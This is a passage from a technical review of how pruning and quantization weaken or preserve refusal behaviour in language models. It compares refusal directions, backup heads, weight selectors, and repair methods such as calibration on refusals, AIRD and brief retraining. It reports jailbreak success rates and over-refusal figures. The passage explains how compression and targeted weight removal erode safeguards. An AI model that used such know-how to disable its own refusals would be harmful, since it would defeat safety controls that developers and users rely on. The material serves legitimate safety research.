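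Even so, safety training worked better when confined to the circuit's rows than to the same number of random rows. Averaged over four runs, attacks on Llama-3-8B succeeded 50.3% of the time before training, 20.3% after training random rows, and 5.5% after training the circuit. The gap between training random rows and training the circuit was 8.5 percentage points for Qwen and 7.2 for Mistral. Training random rows still produced most of the improvement on Llama, so choosing the right rows helps but isn't essential.

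### One refusal direction or several

A similar dispute concerns activations. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues argued that a single direction largely controls refusal, since adding it to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests and removing it suppresses refusals of harmful ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed eleven directions from different kinds of request, including harmful ones, ones too vague to answer, ones the model couldn't fulfil, and harmless ones that looked dangerous. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, or an angle of 53 to 66 degrees.

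Yet adding any of the eleven directions had nearly the same effect. Gemma refused 92–100% of requests that warranted a refusal and 93–100% of harmless ones. It refused almost everything at that strength, so differences between the directions would be hard to see, but the group reports a similar trade-off at lower strengths. The wording of the refusals did differ. Some directions led to moral objections, others to short statements of confusion or reminders that the model isn't human.

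Removing directions separated them more clearly. A direction common to all eleven categories accounted for 81% of Gemma's refusals on a mixed test set, while no single category's direction accounted for more than 14%. Sparse autoencoders similarly showed a small set of features active in every kind of refusal and many others specific to a topic or style. Both sides are therefore partly right, because one direction can control how often a model refuses even though several mechanisms feed into it.

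A refusal direction computed from one kind of request may not reveal damage to refusals of other kinds of request, which is a further reason not to rely on an intact refusal direction after compression.

### Components that look idle

Backup components are a problem for localisation as well as for pruning. Suppose that either of two heads, A or B, can trigger a refusal alone, so that only removing both ends the refusals. If D is the damage from a removal, the part that the single tests miss is

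D(A and B) − D(A) − D(B) = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1

All of the damage is in the combination.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how backup heads compensate for removed ones in GPT-2's name-completion circuit. The intact model favours the correct name over the wrong one by a margin of 2.57. Removing the three heads that mainly supply the correct name changed the margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

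A backup can be completely invisible in the intact model. The group proves that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activations, the same gradients and the same effect when removed, so no score built from these can tell them apart. Testing every combination isn't practical, since even pairs of 1,024 heads number about 524,000. The group's solution is to remove the known heads first and test every other component again:

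score(u) = effect of removing u after the known heads are gone − effect of removing u from the intact model

This method needs only two tests per component. In GPT-2, it ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score taken from the intact model. Some of the top-ranked heads were still false positives, because only 8 of the 141 candidates were backups. The method also needs a set of main components to start from, so it can only complete an existing localisation.

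*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) questions whether backup heads are dormant. It argues that some of the apparent repair comes from heads that already push against the correct answer in the intact model. On this account, their effect changes when the main heads are removed, so this part of the repair does not require dormant heads to become active. Either way, developers face the same practical problem, because the effect of removing one head depends on which others are present.

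The measurements above come from a name-completion task, but refusals may work in a similar way. Joad and colleagues cite work by Prakash and colleagues on refusal features that stay dormant until earlier ones are suppressed. Compression could easily remove these backup features, because their importance scores would be low on both refusals and ordinary text. A pruned model could then pass a refusal test despite having lost its backup features, which would leave it more vulnerable to further compression or a jailbreak.

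### An audit of seven selectors

*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether selectors, its term for methods that rank a model's parts, identify the parts that matter. The selectors ranked the rows of the weight matrices. Each row produces one output number, and setting the row to zero turns off that output without retraining. Llama-3.1-8B has about 1.4 million of these rows.

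The seven selectors were random ranking, weight magnitude, Wanda, mean activation, LRP, integrated gradients and a consensus that averages each row's rank under LRP and integrated gradients. Integrated gradients adds up the gradient at 16 steps between a zero input and the real one, which makes it less sensitive to slight changes than a single gradient. Removing the rows that a good selector ranks lowest should do little harm, while removing those it ranks highest should do a lot.

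The group ran this test on five models with about 1 to 12 billion weights each. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B with 30% of the rows removed. Rank stability is the correlation between the ranking from 8 text samples and the ranking from 128.

| Selector | Rank stability | Perplexity without the lowest 30% | Perplexity without the highest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
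| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 | 1.40 million |
| Consensus | 0.945 | 66 | 1.54 million |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 | 8.32 million |
| Magnitude | – | 1.05 million | 2.03 million |
| Random | – | 762,286 | 645,432 |

A selector can produce a stable ranking while measuring the wrong thing, although developers sometimes take stability as a sign of reliability. Of the five selectors that the group checked for stability, Wanda had the most stable ranking, yet removing the rows it ranked lowest did the most damage. Magnitude uses no text, so its ranking can't change between samples, but removing its lowest-ranked rows still did more damage than removing random ones.

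This is consistent with Wanda's good results in ordinary pruning, because Wanda works best when it compares single weights that feed the same output. Eswar and colleagues instead summed its scores over each row and compared rows across the whole model. None of the seven is a good way to compress this model at 30%. Even the consensus cut mean accuracy over eight tasks from 67% to 39%, compared with about 30% for the failed selectors.

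In the second half of the audit, the group tried to add refusals by removing rows that favour compliance. They scored how strongly each row pushed the model towards openings such as "Sure" and away from openings such as "Unfortunately", then compared the scores for harmful requests with those for matched harmless ones. They used a penalty to protect rows that matter for language in general. The group chose the rows using 64 pairs of requests and tested the results on 500 new harmful and 500 new harmless requests in each of five areas.

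On Llama-3.1-8B, the three selectors based on attribution raised refusals of hate and crime requests to between 82% and 95%, with at most 8% of the matched harmless requests refused. Mean activation had the opposite effect, and refusals of hate requests fell from 48.8% to 12.4%. (The paper's introduction says that the most stable selector reduced refusals, but this merges two results. Wanda was the most stable, and the group didn't test it on refusals.)

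To check that the choice of rows mattered, the group removed the same number of rows from each layer, but picked them at random. The table compares the resulting refusal rates with those after removing the rows selected using LRP. The random column shows the average over three random sets of rows.

| Requests | Rows removed | LRP's rows | Random rows in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81.4% | 27.4% |
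| Crime | 2% | 92.6% | 26.4% |
| Adult | 1% | 49.8% | 4.3% |
| Medical | 10% | 76.8% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 10% | 56.0% | 0.5% |

LRP's choice of rows clearly mattered in all five areas, but only the edits for the first three left a usable model. For medical and legal requests, removing 10% of the rows reduced the score on school mathematics to zero. The hate and crime edits also lowered the mathematics score by 22 to 34 points, and refusals on a harder set of harmless requests rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. The low over-refusal rate on matched requests therefore understates how often the edited models refuse harmless requests. Each refusal rate is also the best of 36 settings, and the way an answer opens affects both the scoring and the judge.

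The top 1% of rows ranked by LRP and by integrated gradients had a Jaccard overlap of only 3–6%, meaning that about 6–11% of each set was shared, but both sets made the model refuse. Integrated gradients did better in nine of ten comparisons on the two smaller Llama models, while on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B each method did better in some comparisons. Eswar and colleagues conclude that many different sets of rows can produce refusals. Their audit tests whether a set is sufficient to change the behaviour and whether random sets fail to do the same, but not whether the set is necessary for the behaviour.

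### Checks that a localisation has to pass

The first test is to compare the supposed refusal set with random sets of equal size, because removing anything from a model can change its refusals. In the audit, removing a random 2% of the rows cut refusals of hate requests from 48.8% to about 27%. If removing a supposed refusal set of that size produced the same fall, the set would be no better than a random one. The random sets should also take as many parts from each layer as the supposed refusal set does, since damage to some layers spreads further. Three random sets are enough when the difference is as large as in the table, but a useless selector would beat all three a quarter of the time. It would beat 19 random sets only once in 20 times.

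As a stricter control, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random groups of three heads and kept the 16 whose removal disturbed GPT-2 about as much as removing the real trio. When they started from these groups, their method ranked the known backups no better than chance. This rules out the possibility that the method would have ranked the same heads highly after any equally severe damage.

The effect also has to appear on prompts that were not used to choose the weights, preferably from another source. Wei and colleagues used 420 instructions to find the weights and another 100 for testing, but all came from one collection, so the test could miss weights that refusals of other kinds of request depend on. The overlaps that Li, Su and colleagues measured suggest this is a real risk.

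New prompts should also cover new formats. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same harmful requests in ordinary conversation and with tools that could carry them out. Refusal rates were 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points lower when the models were told to use the tools. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of the requests in conversation, between 40% and 55% when the tools were merely visible, and 10% when told to use them.

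The models could still recognise the harm, since the researchers could read it from the activations in both settings, but the harm signal relied on partly different neurons in each. In all seven models that weren't mixtures of experts, switching off the neurons selected for one setting weakened that setting's harm signal more than switching off the other setting's neurons or a matched random set. Rodríguez and colleagues measured the harm signal, not refusals, but a developer who located refusals using only chat prompts could miss weights that an agent needs to refuse.

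To check for components that back each other up, the researcher removes the whole set from a test copy of the model and compares the damage with the sum of the individual effects. If the joint damage is much larger, the individual scores understated how much these components matter together. This comparison can detect that A and B back each other up only if the set contains both. If it contains only A, the researcher needs to score the remaining components again after the removal, which can reveal components such as B that became important only once A was gone.

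Finally, running a second selector shows how far the result depends on the method. The two lists don't have to match. LRP and integrated gradients selected mostly different rows, and both sets produced refusals. If both sets pass the other checks, the developer has probably found two parts of a redundant mechanism, so neither list should be treated as complete. If only one set passes, the selector that chose the other was unreliable on that model.

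Agreement between attribution methods is more useful when deciding what to cut. On Llama-3.1-8B, removing only the rows that both LRP and integrated gradients ranked in their lowest 30% gave a perplexity of 10.7, compared with 66 for the consensus ranking. Part of this gain comes from removing fewer rows, since a row had to be on both lists. The comparison used ordinary text, so a developer would still have to check that the removed rows contribute nothing to refusals.

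## Protecting and repairing safeguards during compression

A developer who has found and tested a list of refusal weights can exempt them from compression. The developer can also preserve refusals by changing the calibration text, choosing what to prune for each request, repairing the compressed model or retraining it briefly. Several of these methods don't need a list of refusal weights. Interpretability is worth the extra work here only if knowing which parts of the model refusals depend on works better than using more refusals as data.

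### Refusals in the calibration text

The simplest option is to include harmful requests and the model's own refusals in the calibration set. With Wanda, this raises the scores of weights whose inputs are active during refusals. It works without first locating the weights responsible for refusal, as long as refusals in the calibration set use the same weights as refusals in deployment.

In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) used Wanda to prune Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 50% sparsity. They calibrated Wanda either on ordinary instructions or entirely on refusals of requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. They then attacked the models with adversarial suffixes, which are strings of text found by automatic search to break refusals. The attacks succeeded against Llama-2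 9% of the time before pruning, 24% after pruning with ordinary calibration and 13% after pruning with refusal calibration. For Llama-3, the figures were 1%, 13% and 4%.

Calibrating on refusals adds no computation, but it lowered mean accuracy over five ordinary tasks by 1.7 points on Llama-2 and 0.3 points on Llama-3. The test requests also came from AdvBench, so the benefit could be smaller for other kinds of request.

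Using more calibration samples doesn't always make a pruned model safer. *Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining* (2026) describes a safety-oriented way of pruning Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model (one that accepts images as well as text). The pruned model's resistance to jailbreaks peaked at about 64 calibration samples and declined gradually as the set grew to 512. The paper suggests that larger sets also activate parts of the model that have little to do with safety.

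If the compression method also trains the model, the answers in the calibration set matter as much as the requests. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) quantized Llama-2-7B-chat to 4 bits with AQLM, which fine-tunes the model as it quantizes. Harmful requests succeeded 0.3% of the time before quantization, 18.5% after quantization with ten harmless samples, and 77.4% after quantization with ten harmful requests and harmful answers to them. Developers who include harmful requests in the calibration set for such a method therefore have to pair them with refusals.

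### Exempting weights or giving them more bits

Exempting a small set of weights from pruning costs very little. If a developer protects 3% of the weights and still wants 50% sparsity, the rest need a sparsity of 51.5%. In quantization, the cost is memory. If a share f of the weights stays at 16 bits and the rest use 4, the average is

16f + 4(1 − f) = 4 + 12f bits

or 4.36 bits when f is 3%. Scattered 16-bit weights also need stored positions and a kernel that can use them, much like scattered zeros. This option relies heavily on localisation, since a refusal weight missing from the list gets no protection.

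Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, score each weight by the average squared gradient of the loss on two kinds of text:

safety score = I_safety − β · I_general

Here I is that average and β sets how strongly a weight's importance for general text lowers its score. They compute a similar score for fairness from pairs of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, add the two scores, and keep the top-scoring weights at 16 bits. They report that this reduces the loss of both safety and fairness without retraining. One weakness of adding the scores is that if fairness gradients were typically 100 times larger than safety gradients, the combined list would contain almost no weights chosen for safety.

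In one experiment, Chen and colleagues kept the weights with the highest SNIP scores at 16 bits and reduced the others to 4 bits, without retraining. They tested Llama-2-7B-chat under six sampling settings that tend to weaken refusals. On average, harmful requests succeeded 24.6% of the time with the original model, 36.4% with plain 4-bit AWQ and 25.0% with the protected version.

However, the paper's default is to treat 60% of the weights as critical. If the group used that share here, the "4-bit" model averaged 11.2 bits per weight. Extra memory alone doesn't explain the result, because plain AWQ at 8 bits still averaged 34.6%. But such a large loss at 8 bits is surprising, given how little the 8-bit models changed in Kadadekar's study.

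Protecting safety-critical components only helps if they have been identified correctly. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) identified 30 components as critical to safety by activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see which ones restore a behaviour. In a model pruned to 50% sparsity, the rate of coherent refusals was 32.5% after removing these components and 32.6% after removing random ones. Protecting the 30 components would probably have achieved nothing, although removing them could also have had little effect because backup components took over.

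### Changing what quantization preserves

Besides reproducing the original's outputs, the quantization method that Wee and colleagues propose pushes the quantized model away from the base model, the version that existed before safety training:

loss = KL(chat ‖ quantized) − α · KL(base ‖ quantized)

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The chat term covers the 500 next tokens with the highest probability under the chat model. The base term covers the 500 whose probabilities differ most between the chat and base models. The value of α is 0.75. The method requires the base model, but not harmful requests or localisation. It adds about 4 minutes to quantizing a 7-billion-weight model.

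The group stored both weights and activations in 4 bits and tested the models on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety. Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.6% before quantization, 57.5% with the best earlier method and 60.1% with the new one. For Qwen2-7B, the corresponding scores were 69.4%, 66.5% and 66.8%. These scores measure how often a model picks the safe answer, which is different from refusing a harmful request. The differences between a chat model and its base model on the Wikipedia calibration text may also have little to do with refusals.

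Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, do use an interpretability tool. They train a linear probe on each layer of a safe model to separate harmful from harmless requests. They then tune the scaling and clipping used in quantization so that activations h on harmless requests stay the same, while those on harmful requests minimise

log(1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where w and b define the probe's boundary. This pushes h further onto the harmful side, where the safe model would refuse.

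The method repairs safety that a model lost during fine-tuning, before it was compressed. Llama-2-7B-chat had a harmful score of 51% after fine-tuning on data that was one-fifth malicious. Quantizing it to 8 bits with this method reduced the score to 11%, and accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. The process takes less than 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card. The main comparison doesn't include ordinary 8-bit quantization of the same fine-tuned model, which would show how much of the drop in harmful score came from the probes.

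### Choosing what to keep for each request

Pruning can also vary with the request. Probe Pruning runs a small part of the input through a few layers, then uses the resulting activations to decide which channels to skip. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio et al., 2025) adds a check for harmful requests to this method to produce Alignment-Aware Probe Pruning (AAPP).

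Before deployment, the group records how active each channel is on general web text, on harmless prompts and on harmful ones. This gives three stored profiles. For new input, the method selects a few important tokens and runs only those a few layers ahead. It turns their channel activity into shares p that add up to 1, and measures their distance from the harmful and harmless profiles:

KL = Σ p · log(p / q)

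where q is the stored profile. If the input looks more like the harmful profile, the method reserves the channels that are most active on harmful prompts. It fills the remaining places using an ordinary importance score, which combines the size of the weights with live and stored activity, and processes the full input with the channels it has kept.

In the experiments, the reserved share was 30% of all channels. At a pruning ratio of 0.3, a layer with 1,000 channels keeps 700. When the check detects harm, 300 of these are reserved and the other 400 are chosen by the ordinary score.

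At that ratio, Llama-2-7B-chat refused 57% of a set of jailbreak prompts with AAPP, 38% with plain Probe Pruning and 32% with random pruning. The paper doesn't give the unpruned model's refusal rate alongside these figures, so they don't show how much of its safety was preserved. The accuracy table measures agreement with the unpruned model, not safety, because the unpruned model gets perfect scores by definition.

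The figures in the text and table also differ. In the table, plain Probe Pruning failed to refuse 31.3% of the time and AAPP 25.4%, a gap of 5.9 points. In the text, the rates are 35.3% and 21.6%, a gap of 13.7 points.

The printed rule for detecting harm seems to be backwards. It reserves channels when

KL_harmful − KL_harmless ≥ threshold

Suppose there are only two channels, with shares of 0.2 and 0.8 for the new request, 0.3 and 0.7 in the harmful profile, and 0.7 and 0.3 in the harmless one. The request is much closer to the harmful profile, at a distance of 0.03, than to the harmless one, at 0.53. Subtracting the second distance from the first gives −0.5, so with any positive threshold the rule reserves nothing. The paper's diagram describes the opposite rule, so the formula is probably a misprint. But if the code follows the formula, something other than detecting harm must explain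 the improvement.

The basis for calling the reserved channels "alignment-critical" is also weak, because the method selects them by their activity on harmful prompts without excluding channels that are active on all text. In the audit by Eswar and colleagues, selection by mean activation even reduced refusals. Reserving the 300 channels most active on harmless prompts would be a useful control.

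An operator would have to keep the whole model in memory, because the next request may need any channel. Patel and colleagues also estimate the arithmetic saved instead of measuring the time saved. Probe Pruning selects channels for a whole batch at once, and the batches here contained 20 prompts. One harmful request among 19 harmless ones might not change the average enough to trigger the protection.

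### Repairs without retraining

Chhabra and Khalili based their repair on how compression changed the refusal direction. In every compressed model they examined, a single direction still controlled refusal, since removing it weakened refusals and adding it caused them. Quantization hardly moved the direction (cosine similarity to the original of at least 0.99), while pruning moved it much more (0.34 to 0.90). They conclude that this difference explains why pruned models tend to be less safe than quantized ones.

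Their own results count against that explanation. Calibrating Wanda on refusals moved the direction further than ordinary calibration did. Similarity to the original direction was 0.35 rather than 0.54 on Llama-2, and 0.73 rather than 0.90 on Llama-3. Yet the models calibrated on refusals resisted attacks better. The size of the shift is also uncertain, because they searched each model separately for the layer and token that gave the most effective direction. The search chose the same layer and token as in the original for only one pruned model, whose similarity was 0.90. Kadadekar's quantized models lost refusals even though the direction barely changed.

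The repair, Artificially Inducing Refusal Direction (AIRD), changes the matrices that write to the residual stream in one layer:

W_new = W + α · r · rᵀ · W

Here r is the original model's refusal direction, and rᵀW is the matrix's existing component along it. If r has length 1 and α is 0.02, the repair strengthens that component by 2%. The printed formula uses r at its full length, which would multiply the increase by the length squared. AIRD needs a few hundred prompts to find the direction but no training. It also fills in the zeros in the matrices it changes, so the edited layer loses its sparsity.

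The paper reports AIRD's effects as relative changes, including reductions in attack success of up to 41%. The table converts these to absolute rates and compares them with calibration on refusals. "Altered sampling" attacks change how the model picks tokens, with or without the usual chat format.

| Model and attack | Unpruned | Ordinary calibration | Ordinary calibration + AIRD | Refusal calibration, no AIRD |
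|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, direct request | 16% | 17% | 14% | 17% |
| Llama-2, suffix | 9% | 24% | 14% | 13% |
| Llama-2, altered sampling, chat format | 0.6% | 2.2% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Llama-2, altered sampling, no format | 27% | 32% | 28% | 26% |
| Llama-3, direct request | 1% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| Llama-3, suffix | 1% | 13% | 11% | 4% |
| Llama-3, altered sampling, chat format | 5% | 11% | 10% | 7% |
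| Llama-3, altered sampling, no format | 5% | 12% | 10% | 8% |

Changing the calibration text did better than AIRD in seven of the eight rows. AIRD kept slightly more general ability, with mean accuracy 1.6 points higher on Llama-2 and 0.7 points higher on Llama-3. The comparison is rough because many of the differences amount to a few prompts out of 100, and refusals were identified by stock phrases for both methods. Still, it gives a developer little reason to start with the refusal direction.

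Another way to repair a pruned model is to restore some of the deleted weights. Li, Yi and colleagues (2025) do this for vision-language models in *Hierarchical Safety Realignment*. They nearly switch off one attention head at a time and measure how far the model's activations on harmful instructions shift. They then restore deleted weights in the heads with the largest effect, choosing those that score high on refusals and just below the pruning cutoff on ordinary data. In one setting at 50% sparsity, they restore a weight if it ranks in the top 35% on refusals and between the top 50% and top 70% on ordinary data.

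In Qwen2.5-VL, pruning with Wanda raised attack success from 1.9% to 14.5%. Restoring only about two in every million deleted weights reduced it to 11.0%. Across six models pruned with Wanda, this repair recovered between 15% and 104% of the lost safety. The highest figure comes from a model whose attack success had risen by only 2.9 points.

Pruning with SparseGPT instead of Wanda helped much more. With SparseGPT and no repair, 3.1% of attacks on Qwen2.5-VL succeeded, and the model's average score on two ordinary tests was only 1.3 points lower than with Wanda.

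The restored weights may not be specific to safety either. When Li and colleagues pruned Qwen2-VL to 60% sparsity, the repair raised its ordinary score from 48.2 to 63.4 but reduced attack success by only 1.4 points. Restoring an equal number of random weights from the same heads would help to show whether the choice of weights matters. They also tried restoring whole heads, found the result slightly less safe, and inferred that some weights harm safety. The difference was one or two prompts out of 500, which is too small to support that inference.

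### Brief retraining

Retraining can restore refusals even when no one knows where in the model they were lost. In Q-resafe, Chen and colleagues give the same prompts to the original and the quantized model, then train the quantized model to prefer the original's answers to its own. The training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. It updates only the weights with the highest SNIP scores and recomputes the scores periodically.

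They varied the share of weights that training could change in a 4-bit Llama-2-7B-chat. Chat quality is a score out of 10.

| Share of weights updated | Attack success | GPU-hours | Chat quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 | 7.3 |
| 80% | 1.6% | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| None | 42.2% | – | 6.4 |

Updating all the weights gave the safest model and the best answers, while updating only selected weights saved less than one GPU-hour. The 42.2% in the last row comes from a model with no retraining, so it shows the value of retraining, although the paper takes it as evidence that identifying critical weights is crucial. The value of selecting weights remains unknown without a run that updates a random 60% of them.

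In a separate comparison, ordinary DPO took 9.6 GPU-hours to reach an attack success rate of 1.5%, while Q-resafe took 1.2 GPU-hours to reach 1.6%. In the table above, selecting weights cut the time by less than half, so most of this eightfold speedup probably comes from something else.

Deleting whole layers does more damage, and retraining has to restore other skills too. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed two to seven layers from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. Refusals of unsafe prompts fell from 66–97% to 29–51%. They then retrained the pruned models on answers from the original models, dividing a million tokens equally among six kinds of data, one of which included refusals. After retraining, SmolLM2, one of the four models, refused 75% of unsafe prompts.

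In three of the four models, training small additions to every layer worked better than fully retraining the last three layers. This suggests that developers should compare the alternatives in short runs before confining retraining to a few late layers.

### Comparing methods at equal cost

Searching for an elaborate repair uses compute that could go into a simple one. Dhoka and colleagues tested a planner that used 21 short trial runs to decide how to divide the retraining data. The trials used 3.48 million tokens, compared with a million for the retraining itself. When the group instead used all 4.48 million tokens for retraining, divided equally, the results matched or beat the planner's in every model. The planner didn't use interpretability, but ablating heads or training probes also takes compute, which should be counted when comparing those methods with simple retraining.

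None of the studies above compares localisation, refusal calibration and brief retraining using the same compute and the same set of refusals, and there doesn't appear to be a published study that does. A fair test would compress one model to a fixed size and compare three uses of the same few hundred refusals: calibrating the compression, choosing which weights to protect, and retraining the model. It would also protect a random set of weights of the same size, as a control. For now, the partial comparisons favour adding refusals to the calibration text, then retraining briefly if the model still fails to refuse too often.

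### What protected refusals leave exposed

Protecting refusals doesn't guarantee that a model stays truthful, and the main experiments above don't measure truthfulness. In *UniComp*, quantization reduced truthfulness even where the safety score stayed steady. Answering truthfully depends on knowledge spread across many subjects, so a calibration set full of refusals could reduce truthfulness by displacing ordinary text.

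Bias needs its own data and tests. Al Hakim and colleagues include it in their protection score, but their results for models quantized without protection vary too much to support their claim that quantization consistently degrades fairness. All five quantization methods slightly improved Qwen-2.5-7B on one measure of stereotyping. AWQ cut Gemma-7B's score on a test of biased toxicity judgements from 0.487 to 0.412, but chance is 0.5, so the original score was already uninformative.

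They also report that quantization weakened safety more in Korean and Arabic than in English. AdvBench, which several of these methods use to find or preserve refusals, is in English. Even within one language, lists of refusal weights change with the choice of requests, so a developer can't assume that protection based on English prompts will carry over to other languages. Protection can also vary by topic. Li and colleagues found that their repair reduced attack success by 3.4 to 3.8 points for discrimination, toxicity and harm, but by less than 2.3 points for other categories.

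Repairing a safeguard can also restore a fault in the original model, such as refusing harmless prompts. In tests by Dhoka and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones before pruning. After the pruned model was retrained on equal shares of each type of data, including the original's refusals, it refused 59% of harmless prompts. The planner gave no tokens to refusals, and the resulting model refused 6% of harmless prompts but only 50% of unsafe ones. The paper's safety score averages correct behaviour on the two kinds of prompt, so the original scored about 0.73 and the planned version about 0.72, although the planned version refused far fewer unsafe prompts.

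## Pruning a model to remove harmful behaviour

Developers can also prune a model to remove a harmful behaviour. They look for the weights that produce toxic or dangerous answers and set those weights to zero. The usual alternatives are fine-tuning, which trains the model to answer differently, and steering, which adds a vector to the activations while the model runs. Pruning needs no training and adds no computation at run time, but it can also damage useful abilities.

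### Choosing what to delete

The methods below all compare a weight's importance on harmful text with its importance on ordinary text, as contrastive localisation does for refusals, but they combine the two scores differently. Hatefi and colleagues subtract a component's LRP relevance on toxic prompts from its relevance on general text, and remove the components with the lowest results. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides a weight's Wanda score on unsafe answers by its score on safe ones, and removes the weights with the highest ratios. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) selects the weights most important for harmful answers, excludes those that also rank high on ordinary tasks, and removes the rest.

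These rules can choose different weights even when the underlying scores are the same, as in this made-up example.

| | Weight A | Weight B | Weight C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance on ordinary text | 10 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Importance on harmful answers | 14 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Ordinary minus harmful | −4 | −3 | −0.3 |
| Harmful divided by ordinary | 1.4 | 2.5 | 4 |

Subtracting each weight's importance for ordinary text from its importance for harmful text would remove A first, even though ordinary text depends on A most. If the harmful score is divided by the ordinary score instead, C goes first, though it hardly matters for either kind of text. A third method takes the two weights that matter most for harmful text, A and B, and excludes A because it matters most for ordinary text. This leaves B, the best choice in this example.

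Dividing the Wanda score on unsafe answers by the score on safe ones also makes a weight's size almost irrelevant, because the size is a factor in both scores and cancels. If an input has a norm of 6 on unsafe answers and 2 on safe ones, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on that input both have a ratio of 3. The ratio therefore ranks inputs more than individual weights.

Orgad and colleagues score each weight with SNIP but keep the sign, giving W · ∂L/∂W, where L measures how badly the model predicts a harmful answer. Setting a weight to zero changes L by about −W · ∂L/∂W. For example, removing a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 raises L by about 0.1, so the harmful answer becomes less likely. Removing a weight with a positive score lowers L and makes the model more harmful.

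### Toxic and repetitive text

Hatefi and colleagues tested their method on OPT-125M. They collected 93 prompts whose responses scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on Perspective API, an automatic measure of toxicity, and compared them with 128 passages of web text. Removing 100 neurons, about 0.3% of those in the first matrices of the MLPs, lowered the average toxicity and left perplexity unchanged. Choosing the neurons with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) worked better than choosing them with Wanda or a plain gradient.

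The paper describes no separate test prompts. Its plot of individual responses covers the same 93 prompts that the group used to choose the neurons, so pruning those neurons may not reduce toxicity on other prompts. The group also picked these prompts for their extreme toxicity scores. A response that scores 0.95 can hardly score higher, so almost any change in wording would lower the average, even if the removed neurons had nothing to do with toxicity. LRP's lead over the other methods suggests that the choice of neurons mattered. Removing 100 random neurons and testing on new prompts would show how much it mattered. For now, the experiment shows only that pruning made 93 very toxic responses milder on average, not that the model became less toxic overall.

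The group's experiment on repetition has the same weakness. It used 53 prompts for which fewer than half of the tokens in the model's response were distinct. Removing about 7,000 individual weights made the responses less repetitive. The group produced the repetition by making the model always choose the most probable token, so an obvious baseline is to let the model sample instead, which requires no pruning.

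Perplexity is also a weak check for side effects. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026), pruning components according to one scoring method destroyed reasoning accuracy but barely changed perplexity.

### Fewer unsafe answers and more refusals

Si and colleagues tested larger models on a separate set of harmful requests. They collected each model's answers, labelled them with the safety classifier Llama Guard, and kept 32 representative safe answers and 32 unsafe ones. They then pruned 10% of one weight matrix at a time, until they had removed at least 3% of the model's weights.

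The greedy version of the search always prunes the matrix with the highest score. The beam version tries several matrices at each step, recomputes the scores and keeps the five best models. A good model here should predict safe answers well and unsafe answers badly. (The printed formula rewards the reverse, which is probably a misprint.)

The table compares pruning with preference training (DPO) and with a long prompt that tells the model to put safety first. The over-refusal test uses harmless requests that look suspicious, and utility is a judge model's score out of 10.

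| Model and method | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 22.8% | 22.7% | 8.07 |
| DPO | 17.0% | 23.7% | 7.95 |
| Safety prompt | 0% | 59.7% | 7.33 |
| Pruning 3% in one pass | 11.2% | 36.3% | 2.70 |
| Greedy pruning | 1.67% | 46.0% | 6.96 |
| Beam pruning | 1.17% | 46.0% | 7.13 |
| Mistral-Nemo, original | 24.2% | 17.7% | 8.78 |
| Safety prompt | 0% | 41.7% | 8.39 |
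| Beam pruning | 4.33% | 25.3% | 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small, original | 15.8% | 16.3% | 8.90 |
| Safety prompt | 0% | 61.3% | 8.69 |
| Beam pruning | 3.83% | 24.3% | 8.06 |

Pruning 3% of the weights evenly in one pass ruined the model, although ordinary Wanda can remove half of a model's weights with far less damage. The ratio score may explain this, since it doesn't protect weights that are important for ordinary text. The step-by-step search limits the damage by concentrating the cuts. In all three models, it pruned only the attention output matrices and the second matrices of the MLPs.

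Beam pruning still lowered utility by about one point in every model, and over-refusal doubled in Mistral-7B. Much of the improvement comes from refusing more often, as the model's refusal rate on harmful requests rose from 55.7% to 93.2%. The reported unsafe rate may also be too low, because the researchers never counted an answer as unsafe if it contained a phrase such as "illegal" or "unethical". Harmful instructions followed by a warning with such a phrase would therefore be counted as safe.

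The method also works on an already compressed model. In an 8-bit version of Mistral-7B, beam pruning reduced unsafe answers from 20.7% to 3.83%, while over-refusal rose from 21% to 41%.

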